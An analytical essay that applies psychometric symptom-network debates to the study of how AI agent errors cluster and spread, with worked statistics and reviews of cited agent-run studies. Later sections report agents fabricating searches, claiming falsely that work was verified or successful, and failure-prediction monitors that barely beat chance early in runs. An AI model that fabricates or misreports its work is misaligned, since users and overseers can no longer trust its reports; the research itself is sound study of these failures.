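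The dispute is still substantive. Blocking malformed commands could leave the other failures at 50% or reduce them to 11%, and which happens depends on the agent, whatever the model is called.

van Bork and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, give the network theorists' main reply. Every model of one class has an equivalent in the other, but the two need not be equally plausible accounts of how the data arose. A restriction that makes sense in one often has no clear meaning in the other.

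Epskamp and colleagues demonstrate the equivalence between networks and latent-variable models with a chain of three nodes, in which edges run from the first to the second and from the second to the third. The equivalent latent-variable model has two hidden variables. One raises all three nodes, with loadings of 0.84, 1.19 and 0.84. The other has loadings of 0.84, 0 and −0.84. In the network, the missing edge between the first and third nodes means that they don't affect each other directly. In the latent-variable model, the same fact depends on the effects of two supposedly separate conditions cancelling exactly (0.84 × 0.84 − 0.84 × 0.84 = 0), which would be a strange coincidence.

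Network theorists face the reverse problem when a single factor fits. If four failures have loadings a_1 to a_4 on one factor θ, and θ has the kind of distribution derived above, the edge between failures i and j has strength a_i × a_j, so four numbers determine all six edges. A common cause explains this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why direct influences between failures would produce it.

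This reply depends on judgements of plausibility, and people disagree about those. It also doesn't justify inferring hidden conditions from a table of loadings. Marsman and colleagues show that one network can be converted into very different sets of latent variables that all imply the same data.

### Restricted versions that data can separate

Although the general classes are equivalent, a researcher can compare a network that lacks most of its edges with a factor model that has only one factor, θ. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for others. In *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2018) proved that if one factor underlies all the variables, each partial correlation must lie between zero and the ordinary correlation. A partial correlation that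 is stronger than the ordinary one, or has the opposite sign, counts against the single-factor model.

For example, suppose false beliefs correlate at 0.6 with both invalid commands and skipped checks, which correlate with each other at 0.2. The partial correlation between the last two, adjusted for false beliefs, is

(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.25

No single factor can produce this change of sign. One would expect it if false beliefs led to both other failures while the error messages from invalid commands made the agent more likely to run its tests.

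The proof is for the standard factor model with continuous scores, but a similar argument works for yes-or-no failures with positive loadings. Knowing whether one failure occurred gives some information about θ but doesn't determine it. The other failures still all become more likely as θ increases, so they must remain positively related.

Waldorp and Marsman proved in *Relations between Networks, Regression, Partial Correlation, and the Latent Variable Model* that a common cause leaves an edge between every pair of its effects. Critics had expected an empty network. If the factor model were true of the four failures, network software with enough data would draw six edges of strength 2. A densely connected diagram is therefore no evidence against a hidden condition. Missing edges are better evidence against one, if they are really missing. Many researchers estimate networks with the lasso,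 a penalty that sets weak edges to exactly zero, and Marsman and Rhemtulla warn that such a zero may reflect a lack of data.

van Bork and colleagues (2021) also proposed a test that compares how well a sparse network and a one-factor model fit the same data. It can choose between those two candidates, but other explanations remain. Two hidden conditions can produce a partial correlation that one cannot, so rejecting a single factor does not establish a network.

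Comparisons on real data have been contentious even for intelligence tests, which psychologists have studied for over a century. Dennis McFarland found that latent-variable models generally fitted better than networks, contrary to two earlier studies, and suggested that the earlier results held only for analyses of partial correlations. *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, a reply from one of the criticised teams, argues that McFarland misunderstood some of the methods. Comparisons on agent failures are unlikely to be easier to settle, because failure labels are less reliable than test scores and some overlap by definition.

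### What a table of agent failures can establish

A table of co-occurring failures is most useful for prediction. If three other failures are each present in 89% of the runs that contain an invalid command and 11% of those that don't, a monitor can use invalid commands as a warning, whether or not they cause the other failures. The warning may stop working if developers change the agent. For example, if they block invalid commands, the monitor would flag no runs, although under the factor model the other failures would be as common as before.

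The table can also provide evidence against particular hypotheses. If two failures are negatively related after adjusting for the others, that is evidence against a single condition that promotes them all. If a proposed chain has no direct edge from the first failure to the last, but the two are still related after adjusting for the steps in between, the chain is at least incomplete.

How the researcher builds the table matters as much as the statistics. The table should include successful runs as well as failed ones, and the researcher should merge labels that describe the same mistake. Using a separate table for each model and task rules out lasting differences between models and tasks. If failures still occur together, the cause must be something that differs from one attempt to the next, such as a state that varies between runs or an early wrong guess that leads to other failures.

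A simple table also omits the order of events, which agent records preserve. Knowing the order rules out a later failure causing an earlier one. But it can't show that an early wrong guess led to a later false report, because a hidden condition could have produced both, one after the other.

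## How well symptom-network findings have replicated

An edge in a symptom network is estimated from a limited number of people and may not appear in a second sample. Psychologists have disagreed since 2017 about how often this happens and what counts as a replication. An engineer who ran the same software on a table of agent failures would face the same questions.

### How software draws a network

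The software starts from a table with one row per person and one column per symptom. If the symptoms have continuous scores, an edge is usually a partial correlation, adjusted for every other symptom in the table. For yes-or-no symptoms, the software usually fits the Ising model, for instance with one logistic regression per symptom:

log-odds of x_i = b_i + w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + …

The sum covers every symptom except x_i. This is the rule from the network of four failures, with a separate weight for each pair.

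The number of weights grows quickly. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2017), in *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy*, count 55 parameters for a network of ten symptoms, 210 for 20 symptoms and 1,275 for 50. Most psychological datasets are too small to estimate so many numbers well, so researchers add the lasso penalty. The software then minimises

misfit + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

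where a larger λ (lambda) gives a sparser network. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated predictors, the penalty moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.1, an estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.15, and an estimate of 0.08 becomes exactly 0. An edge close to the cut-off can therefore appear in one sample and be missing from the next, although nothing about the symptoms has changed.

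Researchers use a bootstrap to see how precise the estimated edge weights are. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and estimate the network again. They repeat this a thousand or so times and use the spread of each edge's weight to calculate its confidence interval.

The stability of centrality scores needs a separate check. The most common measure, strength, is the sum of the absolute weights of a symptom's edges. To test it, researchers drop a growing share of participants, recalculate the scores, and see whether the ranking of symptoms holds. The stability coefficient is the largest share they can drop while the new scores still correlate above 0.7 with the original ones. In *The Network Structure of PTSD Symptoms in Children and Adolescents*, Misitano, Tarantino and colleagues (2025) treat 0.25 as the minimum for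 interpreting centrality and 0.5 as a sign of strong stability.

Centrality rankings need to be checked because chance alone can produce them. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried simulated data for 500 people from a network of eight equally central symptoms. The estimated network looked much like the true one, but its centrality scores differed from symptom to symptom. A researcher who saw only the estimate might have recommended treating the symptom that ranked first by chance.

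### The dispute over two surveys

In *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability* (2017), Miriam Forbes, Aidan Wright, Kristian Markon and Robert Krueger compared networks of depression and generalised anxiety symptoms from two very similar population surveys, one American and one Australian. They examined four kinds of network. Association networks use plain correlations, and regularised concentration networks use the penalised estimates described above. Relative importance networks weight an edge by how much one symptom adds to the prediction of another. Directed acyclic graphs have arrows and no loops.

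The association networks were stable. Across the other kinds of network, only 13% to 21% of the edges appeared consistently, and 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one centrality measure in at least one network. Forbes and her co-authors suggested that measurement error partly explained this, since a single interview question is a noisy measure of a symptom. Adjusting an edge for a dozen other answers adds their errors to the estimate.

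Borsboom and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in *False alarm?* (2017) and concluded instead that every kind of network replicated very well. They argued that Forbes's team had implemented some of the methods incorrectly. They also objected to counting disagreements between different kinds of network as failures to replicate. A plain correlation and a partial correlation measure different things, so a pair of symptoms can have one without the other.

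Another objection was that interviewers asked about most symptoms of a disorder only if a person had first reported a core symptom, such as low mood. For everyone else, the dataset recorded the symptoms they weren't asked about as absent, which distorts the correlations between symptoms. This is a fair criticism of the original analysis, but it also weakens the reanalysis as a defence of network findings. If two surveys share an interview design that creates strong correlations, their networks will resemble each other partly because of that design.

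In *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*, Forbes, Wright and colleagues did not accept the reanalysis, and cited a second commentary on their article as support for their view. In 2019 they published two new studies. One followed 403 people who reported 16 symptoms of depression and anxiety twice, a week apart. The other reanalysed four samples of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They again found poor replicability, which they traced to unreliable partial correlations and to real edges that the lasso had removed.

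The replies focused on chance variation between samples. *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* (2021) objects that Forbes's team compared point estimates, the single best guess for each edge, without allowing for the uncertainty around them. Two statistical tests that did allow for it had indicated higher replicability. In a Bayesian reanalysis, Payton Jones, Donald Williams and Richard McNally made the related argument that variation between samples is not the same as a failure to replicate.

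### Why the measures disagree

A hypothetical example shows how the same data can support both sides. Suppose a partial correlation is truly 0.1 in a population, and two teams each study 400 people from it, giving each estimate a standard error of about 0.05. If both teams draw an edge only when their estimate exceeds 0.1, each has an even chance of drawing it. Both will draw it a quarter of the time, neither will a quarter of the time, and exactly one will half the time, so replication is poor when judged by whether the teams draw the same edges.

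Because the two populations have the same edge, a test of whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would wrongly show a difference only about 5% of the time, its built-in error rate.

Comparing whole networks can look better still. If the true weights vary across edges with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the estimates have an error of 0.05, the expected correlation between the two teams' sets of weights is about

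0.12² / (0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.85

The strong edges produce most of this agreement, while the weak ones come and go.

The critics of Forbes's team were right that unstable estimates don't show that the underlying networks differ. But a clinician who wants to choose a target from a diagram needs the particular edge or central symptom to be right, and a correlation of 0.85 for the whole network does not guarantee that. Tests for differences can also miss real ones when samples are small. With 100 people in each group, such a test would miss a real difference of 0.15 about four times in five, so "no significant difference" may mean only that there were too few people to find one.

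### Real differences between groups of patients

In 2018, Eiko Fried and colleagues estimated networks of 16 PTSD symptoms in four groups of patients, 2,782 people in all, who differed in culture, type of trauma and severity. Between groups, the networks' edge weights correlated at 0.62 to 0.74 and their centrality scores at 0.63 to 0.75. These similarities are considerable, but the correlations alone don't show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance and how much to real differences between the groups' networks.

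Epskamp, Isvoranu and Cheung (2021), in *Meta-analytic Gaussian Network Aggregation*, built a model to separate the two. It treats each sample's table of correlations as a sum of three parts:

sample correlations = population correlations + sampling error + heterogeneity

Heterogeneity means real variation between the groups. The number of people determines how much variation to expect from sampling error, so the model can attribute any excess to heterogeneity. Suppose two symptoms correlate at 0.4 on average, and each study has 400 people. Sampling error alone would make the observed correlations vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If their actual standard deviation is 0.09, the heterogeneity has a standard deviation of √(0.09² − 0.04²), or about 0.08, and most of the variation is real.

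The model's fixed-effects version assumes no heterogeneity and estimates one network for everyone, while its random-effects version estimates an average network and the variation around it. If groups differ, pooling them under the fixed-effects version makes the shared network look more certain than it is.

A later meta-analysis of 33 PTSD studies, which Misitano and colleagues summarise, found substantial heterogeneity and no single symptom that was most central across networks. The three strongest edges linked an exaggerated startle response with hypervigilance, avoiding thoughts of the trauma with avoiding activities, and feeling detached with a narrowed range of emotions. An earlier review of 20 studies also found the first two among the strongest.

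These edges are the best replicated in the literature, but they are also the most likely to reflect overlapping questions. People who avoid reminders of a trauma may well say yes to both avoidance items because the items are nearly the same question. The strongest associations in Misitano and colleagues' own review of 12 studies of young people likewise joined symptoms from the same diagnostic cluster. Replicating such an edge therefore doesn't show that one symptom causes another.

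Which symptoms were highly central also depended on the symptom list. In the earlier review, intrusive thoughts were highly central in many networks based on the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, but a persistent negative emotional state was highly central in networks based on the fifth edition, which revised the list.

### How much evidence a published edge carries

A network diagram shows each edge as present or absent, even when the data are inconclusive. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) added a category for inconclusive edges in its reanalysis of 293 networks from 126 published papers. For each possible edge, the researchers calculated an inclusion Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit networks with and without that edge. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the edge exists, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse.

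A third of the edges had a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3, which leaves open whether those edges exist. About half had weak evidence for presence or absence, and fewer than 20% had strong evidence, meaning a factor above 10 or below 1/10. Most individual edges have too little data behind them to support a confident conclusion either way, though the researchers emphasise that the published results are not necessarily wrong.

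This approach helps most with missing edges, because the lasso leaves them ambiguous. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* applies the same kind of Bayes factor to a network of PTSD symptoms in Chinese parents who lost a child in the Wenchuan earthquake. The Bayes factor measures the evidence that two symptoms are unrelated after accounting for the others.

An earlier version of *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* found that larger samples gave stronger evidence. Networks with more than 70 observations per possible edge had enough evidence to settle over half of their edges. Sixteen symptoms have 120 possible edges, so reaching that level would take about 8,400 people. Forbes's team followed 403 people for a week, or about three per possible edge, so instability was to be expected whatever the true network looked like.

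### Centrality as a guide to treatment

Many network studies end by suggesting that clinicians treat the most central symptom, reasoning that improving it would also improve the symptoms connected to it. This reasoning holds only if the centrality score is stable, the edges are causal, and they point outwards from that symptom.

Strength centrality can't show whether a node causes its neighbors or results from them, because it adds up edges regardless of direction. In the invented coding run, the false report of success might have strong edges to the other three failures because all of them lead to it. It would then be the most central node, but if it were prevented, the agent would still edit the wrong file and skip the tests.

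Laura Bringmann and colleagues argued in 2019 that centrality measures, which psychologists borrowed from social network analysis, suit social networks better than symptom networks. Closeness and betweenness, two common centrality measures, depend on the shortest paths between nodes. That makes sense for a rumour passing between friends, but it is much less clear what travels along a chain of partial correlations, or why it would take the shortest route.

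Michael Hallquist, Aidan Wright and Peter Molenaar raised a more damaging problem in the same year. They simulated symptoms with hidden common causes and found that strength often repeated what the factor loadings already showed. The algebra for a single factor explains why. As in the equivalence between the two models, a factor with loadings a_1, a_2 and so on implies edges of strength a_i × a_j. If A is the sum of all the loadings, the strength of node i is a_i × (A − a_i). The difference in strength between nodes i and j is then

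(a_i − a_j) × (A − a_i − a_j)

With at least three nodes and positive loadings, the second bracket is always positive, so the node with the larger loading has the larger strength. For example, loadings of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give strengths of 6, 5.25, 4 and 2.25.

If a hidden condition causes the failures in a network, the most central failure is the best indicator of that condition, but preventing it would leave the condition unchanged. A developer who used the network to decide what to fix would therefore choose the wrong target, and a larger dataset would only make that choice look better supported.

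In *External factors show reproducible local symptom-biomarker associations in middle-aged and older adults*, depressed mood was the most central symptom in both groups of people with heart disease. The researchers warn that this replication does not show that depressed mood causes the other symptoms or is the best one to treat.

Researchers have also tested whether central symptoms predict change. If a central symptom influences many others, a change in it should go along with changes in the rest of the network. In one test with PTSD patients, this held for some centrality measures, but only because of amnesia, the symptom that reviews usually find least central. With fewer than 20 symptoms, one unusual symptom can produce a correlation almost by itself. Once the researchers removed amnesia, no centrality measure they tried predicted change, but two much simpler measures, a symptom's average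 severity and how rarely patients reported it, still did.

Networks estimated for each patient separately have done better. *Predicting the outcome of psychotherapy for chronic depression by person-specific symptom networks* (2024) followed 254 patients through 48 weeks of therapy and for two years afterwards. Adding information from each patient's network to the usual information collected at the start strongly improved predictions of how depressed they would be. But the strengths of links between pairs of symptoms predicted depression better than centrality did, both at the end of therapy and a year later. A letter, *A data re-analysis confirms the value of symptom networks* (2026), supports the predictive finding. A link can help to forecast recovery without being causal, so these results support using networks for prognosis more than for choosing which symptom to treat.

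### Connectivity and recovery

Network theory also predicts that people whose symptoms are strongly connected will have more severe or persistent problems.

*Evaluation of symptom network density as a predictor of treatment outcome* tested whether denser symptom networks predict worse outcomes in 1,375 psychiatric inpatients. Total edge strength at admission was 10.83 among those who did not recover and 7.53 among those who did. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12). *Estimating the prognostic value of cross-sectional network connectivity for treatment response* found a link between connectivity and response to depression treatment, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much patients' scores varied. Variation matters because a group whose members have similar scores tends to show weak correlations, even if the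 symptoms affect one another as strongly as in other groups.

The method of analysis can reverse which group appears to have the denser network. *Relating stability of individual dynamical networks to change in psychopathology* (van der Tuin, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that analysed the same diary data in two ways. One method showed denser networks in people with depression, while the other showed more and stronger links in the healthy group's network, and no relation between a person's own network density and their mental health.

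van der Tuin and colleagues followed individuals over time instead of comparing groups. Sixty-six young adults at increased risk of psychosis, most of them receiving mental health care, filled in a diary every evening for 90 days and did so again a year later. The researchers combined 16 diary items into six scores, for irritation, stress, depression, psychosis, anxiety and confidence. They then estimated how the scores rose and fell together within days for each person in each period.

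For each person, the researchers compared a model that used one network for both periods with a model that used a separate network for each. They used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The single network did better on this criterion for 51 of the 66 people. The link between depression and confidence was particularly consistent, appearing in 59 people's networks in the first period and 60 in the second.

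Meanwhile, most people improved, and the average score on a 90-item symptom questionnaire fell from 189 to 160. The size of the change was similar in the two groups, at 39 points for people with stable networks and 43 for the rest (p = 0.70). The researchers conclude that their results do not support a direct link between severity and this kind of network.

The result is less decisive than it sounds, partly because the test leans towards calling a network stable, since two separate networks require many more parameters than one. In a different dataset, the same test found different networks in only about a quarter of pairs of different people, so it may also miss many changes within one person. Only 15 people had unstable networks, too few to reveal a modest association with recovery. The researchers also removed each person's gradual trend before estimating the networks, although recovery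 might appear as a slow decline in depression and anxiety together.

Even a perfect version of this result would refute only part of network theory, because a person could recover without any change in the network. The strong network of four failures, for example, has the same edges in its clean and fully failing states. The result does count against the idea that people recover because the links between their symptoms weaken. Treatments that aim to weaken those links rely on that idea, and there is still little evidence that successful treatment weakens them.

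### Estimating networks of agent failures

Developers can rerun a fixed model cheaply, but the number of runs they need depends heavily on how many failure categories the codebook has. At 70 runs per possible edge, four failure types would need 420 runs and ten broad families of error would need 3,150. Rahman and colleagues' 88 detailed categories have 3,828 possible edges and would need about 268,000 runs. These figures are rough, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs provides little information per run.

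More runs reduce sampling error but do nothing about faulty labels. Suppose false beliefs lead to invalid commands, and invalid commands lead to skipped checks, with no direct link between the first and the last. Each step has a correlation of 0.6, so false beliefs and skipped checks correlate at 0.36, and their partial correlation is zero once invalid commands are known. Now suppose the labels for invalid commands correlate at only 0.7 with the truth. The two observed correlations with invalid commands fall to 0.42, and the partial correlation becomes

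(0.36 − 0.42²) / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.22

The software would draw a false edge, and a million runs would make it look certain. If the codebook left out invalid commands, the edge would be even stronger, at 0.36. This is a realistic worry, since two language models that labelled the same mistakes for Rahman and colleagues agreed poorly on the exact category. The edge would also replicate in new runs with the same labeller and codebook, just as two surveys with the same interview design can share a distortion.

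Agent runs raise a problem similar to the skipped questions, because a run that crashes at step 5 cannot contain a false report at step 30. If the table records the false report as absent, early crashes will seem to prevent false reports. The developer should mark that entry as missing, or compare only runs that got far enough to produce a final report.

A new model version is equivalent to a new group of patients, but developers have the advantage of being able to estimate the network twice from separate batches of runs of the same version, on the same mix of tasks. The differences between those two estimates show how much the network varies by chance. If the networks for the old and new versions differ by clearly more than that, the network has changed, and a monitor built on the old edges needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

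## What recorded agent runs show about the spread of errors

Records of agent runs keep the steps in order, so researchers can check whether mistakes follow one another more often than they would by chance. They do, by a wide margin, but it is much harder to tell whether the earlier mistakes cause the later ones.

### How often one wrong step follows another

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use (tasks in a terminal) and bioinformatics. In the first two domains, where they had a label for every step, they classified 6,967 mistakes. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

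Errors mostly come in short bursts. If the chance of another wrong step in software engineering stays at 40.4% throughout a burst, the average burst lasts 1/(1 − 0.404), or 1.7 steps. The same calculation gives 2.4 steps for computer use. About 84% of failed runs in these two domains end on a step that looks correct. An agent that has edited the wrong file can take many reasonable steps afterwards, so next-step error rates don't capture damage that surfaces later.

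Rahman and colleagues looked for longer connections by having a language model label each mistake as a "root" fault, which is new, or a "cascade", which follows from an earlier mistake. Root faults made up 69% of reasoning mistakes but only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid commands. Weighting each family of mistakes by its size gives about 45% root faults and 55% cascades overall. The root share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

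This fits the invented coding run, in which a false belief preceded the invalid commands. But the judge infers what caused a mistake from reading a finished run, so it can only identify plausible links. Two judges agreed fairly well on whether mistakes were root or cascade errors (a kappa of 0.64), but both could have accepted the same wrong explanation.

The human annotators agreed better, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. However, the 40.4% and 58.1% also depend on the labels of all the later steps, and Rahman and colleagues don't report agreement on those.

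In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that marked a turning point. Rahman and colleagues suggest that these failures build up through several weak decisions, none of them bad enough to count as an error. A chain of labelled mistakes cannot explain these failures, because they contain no labelled mistake that could have started one. Another 343 runs contained a mistake, but the agent still solved the task.

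Recovery differed greatly between domains. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, although their reasoning had overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests can expose a bug that the agent's reasoning missed and then confirm the repair.

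Within software engineering and within computer use, agents recover from their mistakes at almost the same rate whether or not they notice them. Pooling the domains makes agents that notice their mistakes seem to recover less often, because noticing is most common in computer use, where recovery is rare anyway. Pooling different kinds of run could distort the next-step figures in a similar way.

### The same pattern without contagion

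Suppose that mistakes never influence one another. In 6% of runs the agent errs at 50% of its steps, and in the other 94% it errs at 2%, with every step independent of the last. All runs are equally long. The overall share of wrong steps is

0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 0.0488

and the share of consecutive pairs in which both steps are wrong is

0.06 × 0.50² + 0.94 × 0.02² = 0.0154

The chance of a wrong step after another wrong step is therefore 0.0154/0.0488, or about 32%. After a correct step, it is (0.0488 − 0.0154)/0.9512, or about 3.5%. A wrong step is about nine times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one, even though no mistake has caused another.

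It arises because bad runs, though only 6% of the total, contain 61% of the wrong steps. A wrong step therefore probably belongs to a bad run, where the next step has an even chance of being wrong too.

Heterogeneity means lasting differences between runs, tasks or models that make errors cluster without contagion. Rahman and colleagues' step-labelled runs come from five models and four harnesses working on many different tasks, so they must contain some heterogeneity.

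A slightly different mix reproduces their figures almost exactly. For software engineering, it assumes that 5% of runs err at 62% of steps and the rest at 1.8%. For computer use, it assumes that 15.5% of runs err at 65% of steps and the rest at 1.4%. The table compares these mixes with a simple contagion model, in which all runs are alike and the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. It also shows the share of runs with no wrong step, assuming every run has the average length, which is about 30 steps in software engineering and 31 in computer use.

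| | Observed | Simple contagion | Heterogeneity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering: wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Software engineering: wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Software engineering: runs with no wrong step | 54% | 40% | 55% |
| Computer use: wrong after a correct step | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Computer use: wrong after a wrong step | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
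| Computer use: runs with no wrong step | 55% | 18% | 55% |

The simple contagion model predicts too few runs without errors, especially in computer use, where it predicts 18% and the observed share is 55%. Accounting for unequal run lengths would raise the prediction, though probably not to 55%. This gap is evidence only against contagion that lasts a single step. If one mistake raised the error rate for the rest of the run, errors would be concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs would have none.

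The heterogeneity model's close fit is not strong evidence either, because the model has three adjustable numbers for each domain and only three figures to match. The model also predicts that mistakes are equally common throughout a run, but Rahman and colleagues found more towards the end of failed runs. Contagion would explain that increase, but so would tasks that are hardest in their final stages. The next-step figures are therefore consistent with either no contagion or a great deal of it.

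The labelling rules can also create clusters of errors. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,790 runs in which agents researched difficult questions. They divided each run into spans and counted a span as an error if it introduced a mistaken judgement, relied on one, amplified one or built one into the answer. If an agent adopts a wrong date and uses it in the next three spans, this rule can give four errors in a row. The rule is sensible for finding the unreliable parts of a run, but anyone who calculated next-step rates from these labels would find "contagion" created by the rule.

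### Repeated runs of one task

Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task removes the lasting differences between models and between tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for programs that try to predict, during a run, whether the agent will fail. Researchers usually score these programs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

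In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Yet it uses no information about what the agent does, so it cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

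In one study of large collections of agent runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the pooled score were between runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC as high as 0.945. Among runs of the same model on the same task, monitors that read the run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 in its early stages, where 0.50 is chance. They did better later in a run and with weaker agents. If an early mistake often decides the outcome, current monitors mostly fail to detect it.

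The same design can help to test for contagion. Some attempts at a task may still be worse than others throughout, so a researcher can also give each run its own baseline and check whether steps that follow a bad step are worse than usual for that run. In the example with 6% bad runs, this comparison would show no positive effect.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, made this comparison using Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. The tasks involve everyday and professional software, such as calendars and online shops. Lee focused on 515 model-task pairs in which the model both succeeded and failed at least once. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A call to any other tool counts as "off-canonical".

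An off-canonical call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-canonical by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and uses a separate baseline for each run, so neither a hard task nor a run that is equally bad throughout could produce the increase. The true figure may be slightly higher, because subtracting a run's own average from a short sequence makes neighbouring calls look less alike than they are. For runs of about 20 calls, this lowers the estimate by roughly five points.

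This is better evidence of clustering within runs than the pooled next-step figures, but it shows clustering of unusual tool use, which isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that opens six web pages with an uncommon browser tool makes six off-canonical calls in a row, and all six may be useful. The calls were also nearly as persistent in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so their persistence does little to distinguish the two.

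Adjusting for the run's own baseline also removes only influences that stay constant during the run. If a service goes down for a few minutes, the agent may need substitute tools for several steps. The outage then causes all the unusual calls, even if none of them influences the next. A hidden state that rises and falls during the run, such as the desperation researchers have measured in Claude, could also cause a series of unusual calls. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved condition of the run might explain both the choice of tools and the outcome.

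Wang and colleagues, who studied dependable agents, include Lee's study among the results that support a causal claim. This seems too generous. Lee argues that runs of the same model on the same task differ only through random sampling. Random sampling can explain why two runs diverge, but each later choice of tool also depends on everything the agent has seen by then, so the off-canonical tool calls are not randomly assigned.

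Lee also argues that agents drift away from the usual tools gradually and that no single early mistake decides the run. Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to a similar extent up to the halfway point and differed clearly only near the end. But Lee's measure includes only the names of the tools, not what the agent does with them. In the invented coding run, editing config.yaml uses the same tool as editing settings.toml, so the measure would have shown nothing unusual at the step where the run went wrong.

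Lee's own example looks more like a single wrong turn than gradual drift. The model GLM-4.6 had to create a GitHub milestone from a data file. One attempt succeeded in six steps. Another made the same first five choices, but then fetched a web page with a different tool, made 32 more calls that departed from the canonical path, and failed.

### Where failures start and what agents overlook

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering questions. For each run, they looked for the origin, which they define as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the main collection, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came later by a median of 67% of the run's length. About 42% of all the origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications,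 such as reporting a search that no agent had carried out.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For instance, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

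An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so they fell into the same loop in a different form.

These findings fit a chain in which a false belief stays in the record and later steps rely on it. They also fit the latent-cause view, because a generally careless model would be likely both to make the first mistake and to ignore the evidence against it. A single chain cannot explain the 26 runs in which a second, causally unrelated fault also contributed to the failure.

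Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues do not report how well it agreed with human annotators who followed the same instructions. They did compare the steps Claude marked as origins with an existing human label, which marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.

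Looking for the earliest fault also biases annotators toward early origins. If a run contained three unrelated faults at random points, the median position of the first would be 21% of the way through the run. An annotator who could plausibly link any of them to the failure would report the first as the origin, even if it had done no harm.

The sample also has no successful runs, so it cannot show whether early faults and ignored evidence are more common in runs that fail. Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs they labelled.

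Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by one team of agents, a method that doesn't depend on the annotator, and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Anyone relying on their labels would look for the cause in that agent's mistakes and miss the coordinator's crash.

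### Longer tasks and sudden collapse

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and researchers often describe their errors as "compounding". Failure can become more likely with task length even if no error makes another more likely. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error causes the task to fail, the chance of completing N steps is p^N. At p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps.

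In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how task length affects success using HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, success fell slowly at first and then sharply, and the length at which the sharp drop began differed between domains.

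If each step succeeded independently with the same probability p, the curve would be different, because the chance of completing all N steps would be p^N, which falls fastest at the start. But a sharp drop could also occur without contagion if the added steps are harder than the original ones, if one extension adds several steps, or if a longer record pushes early instructions out of the context window.

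Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to sort failures into seven categories, one of which is "history error accumulation". In their database example, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, and all later results based on that table are too high. This is a clear case of an error spreading through the environment. However, the category implies a causal link, which the judge can only infer from the record. They reported agreement on the categories with a kappa of 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between a person and the judge, but from samples of only 40 failed runs. Planning errors and forgotten instructions stood out more in their results on long tasks.

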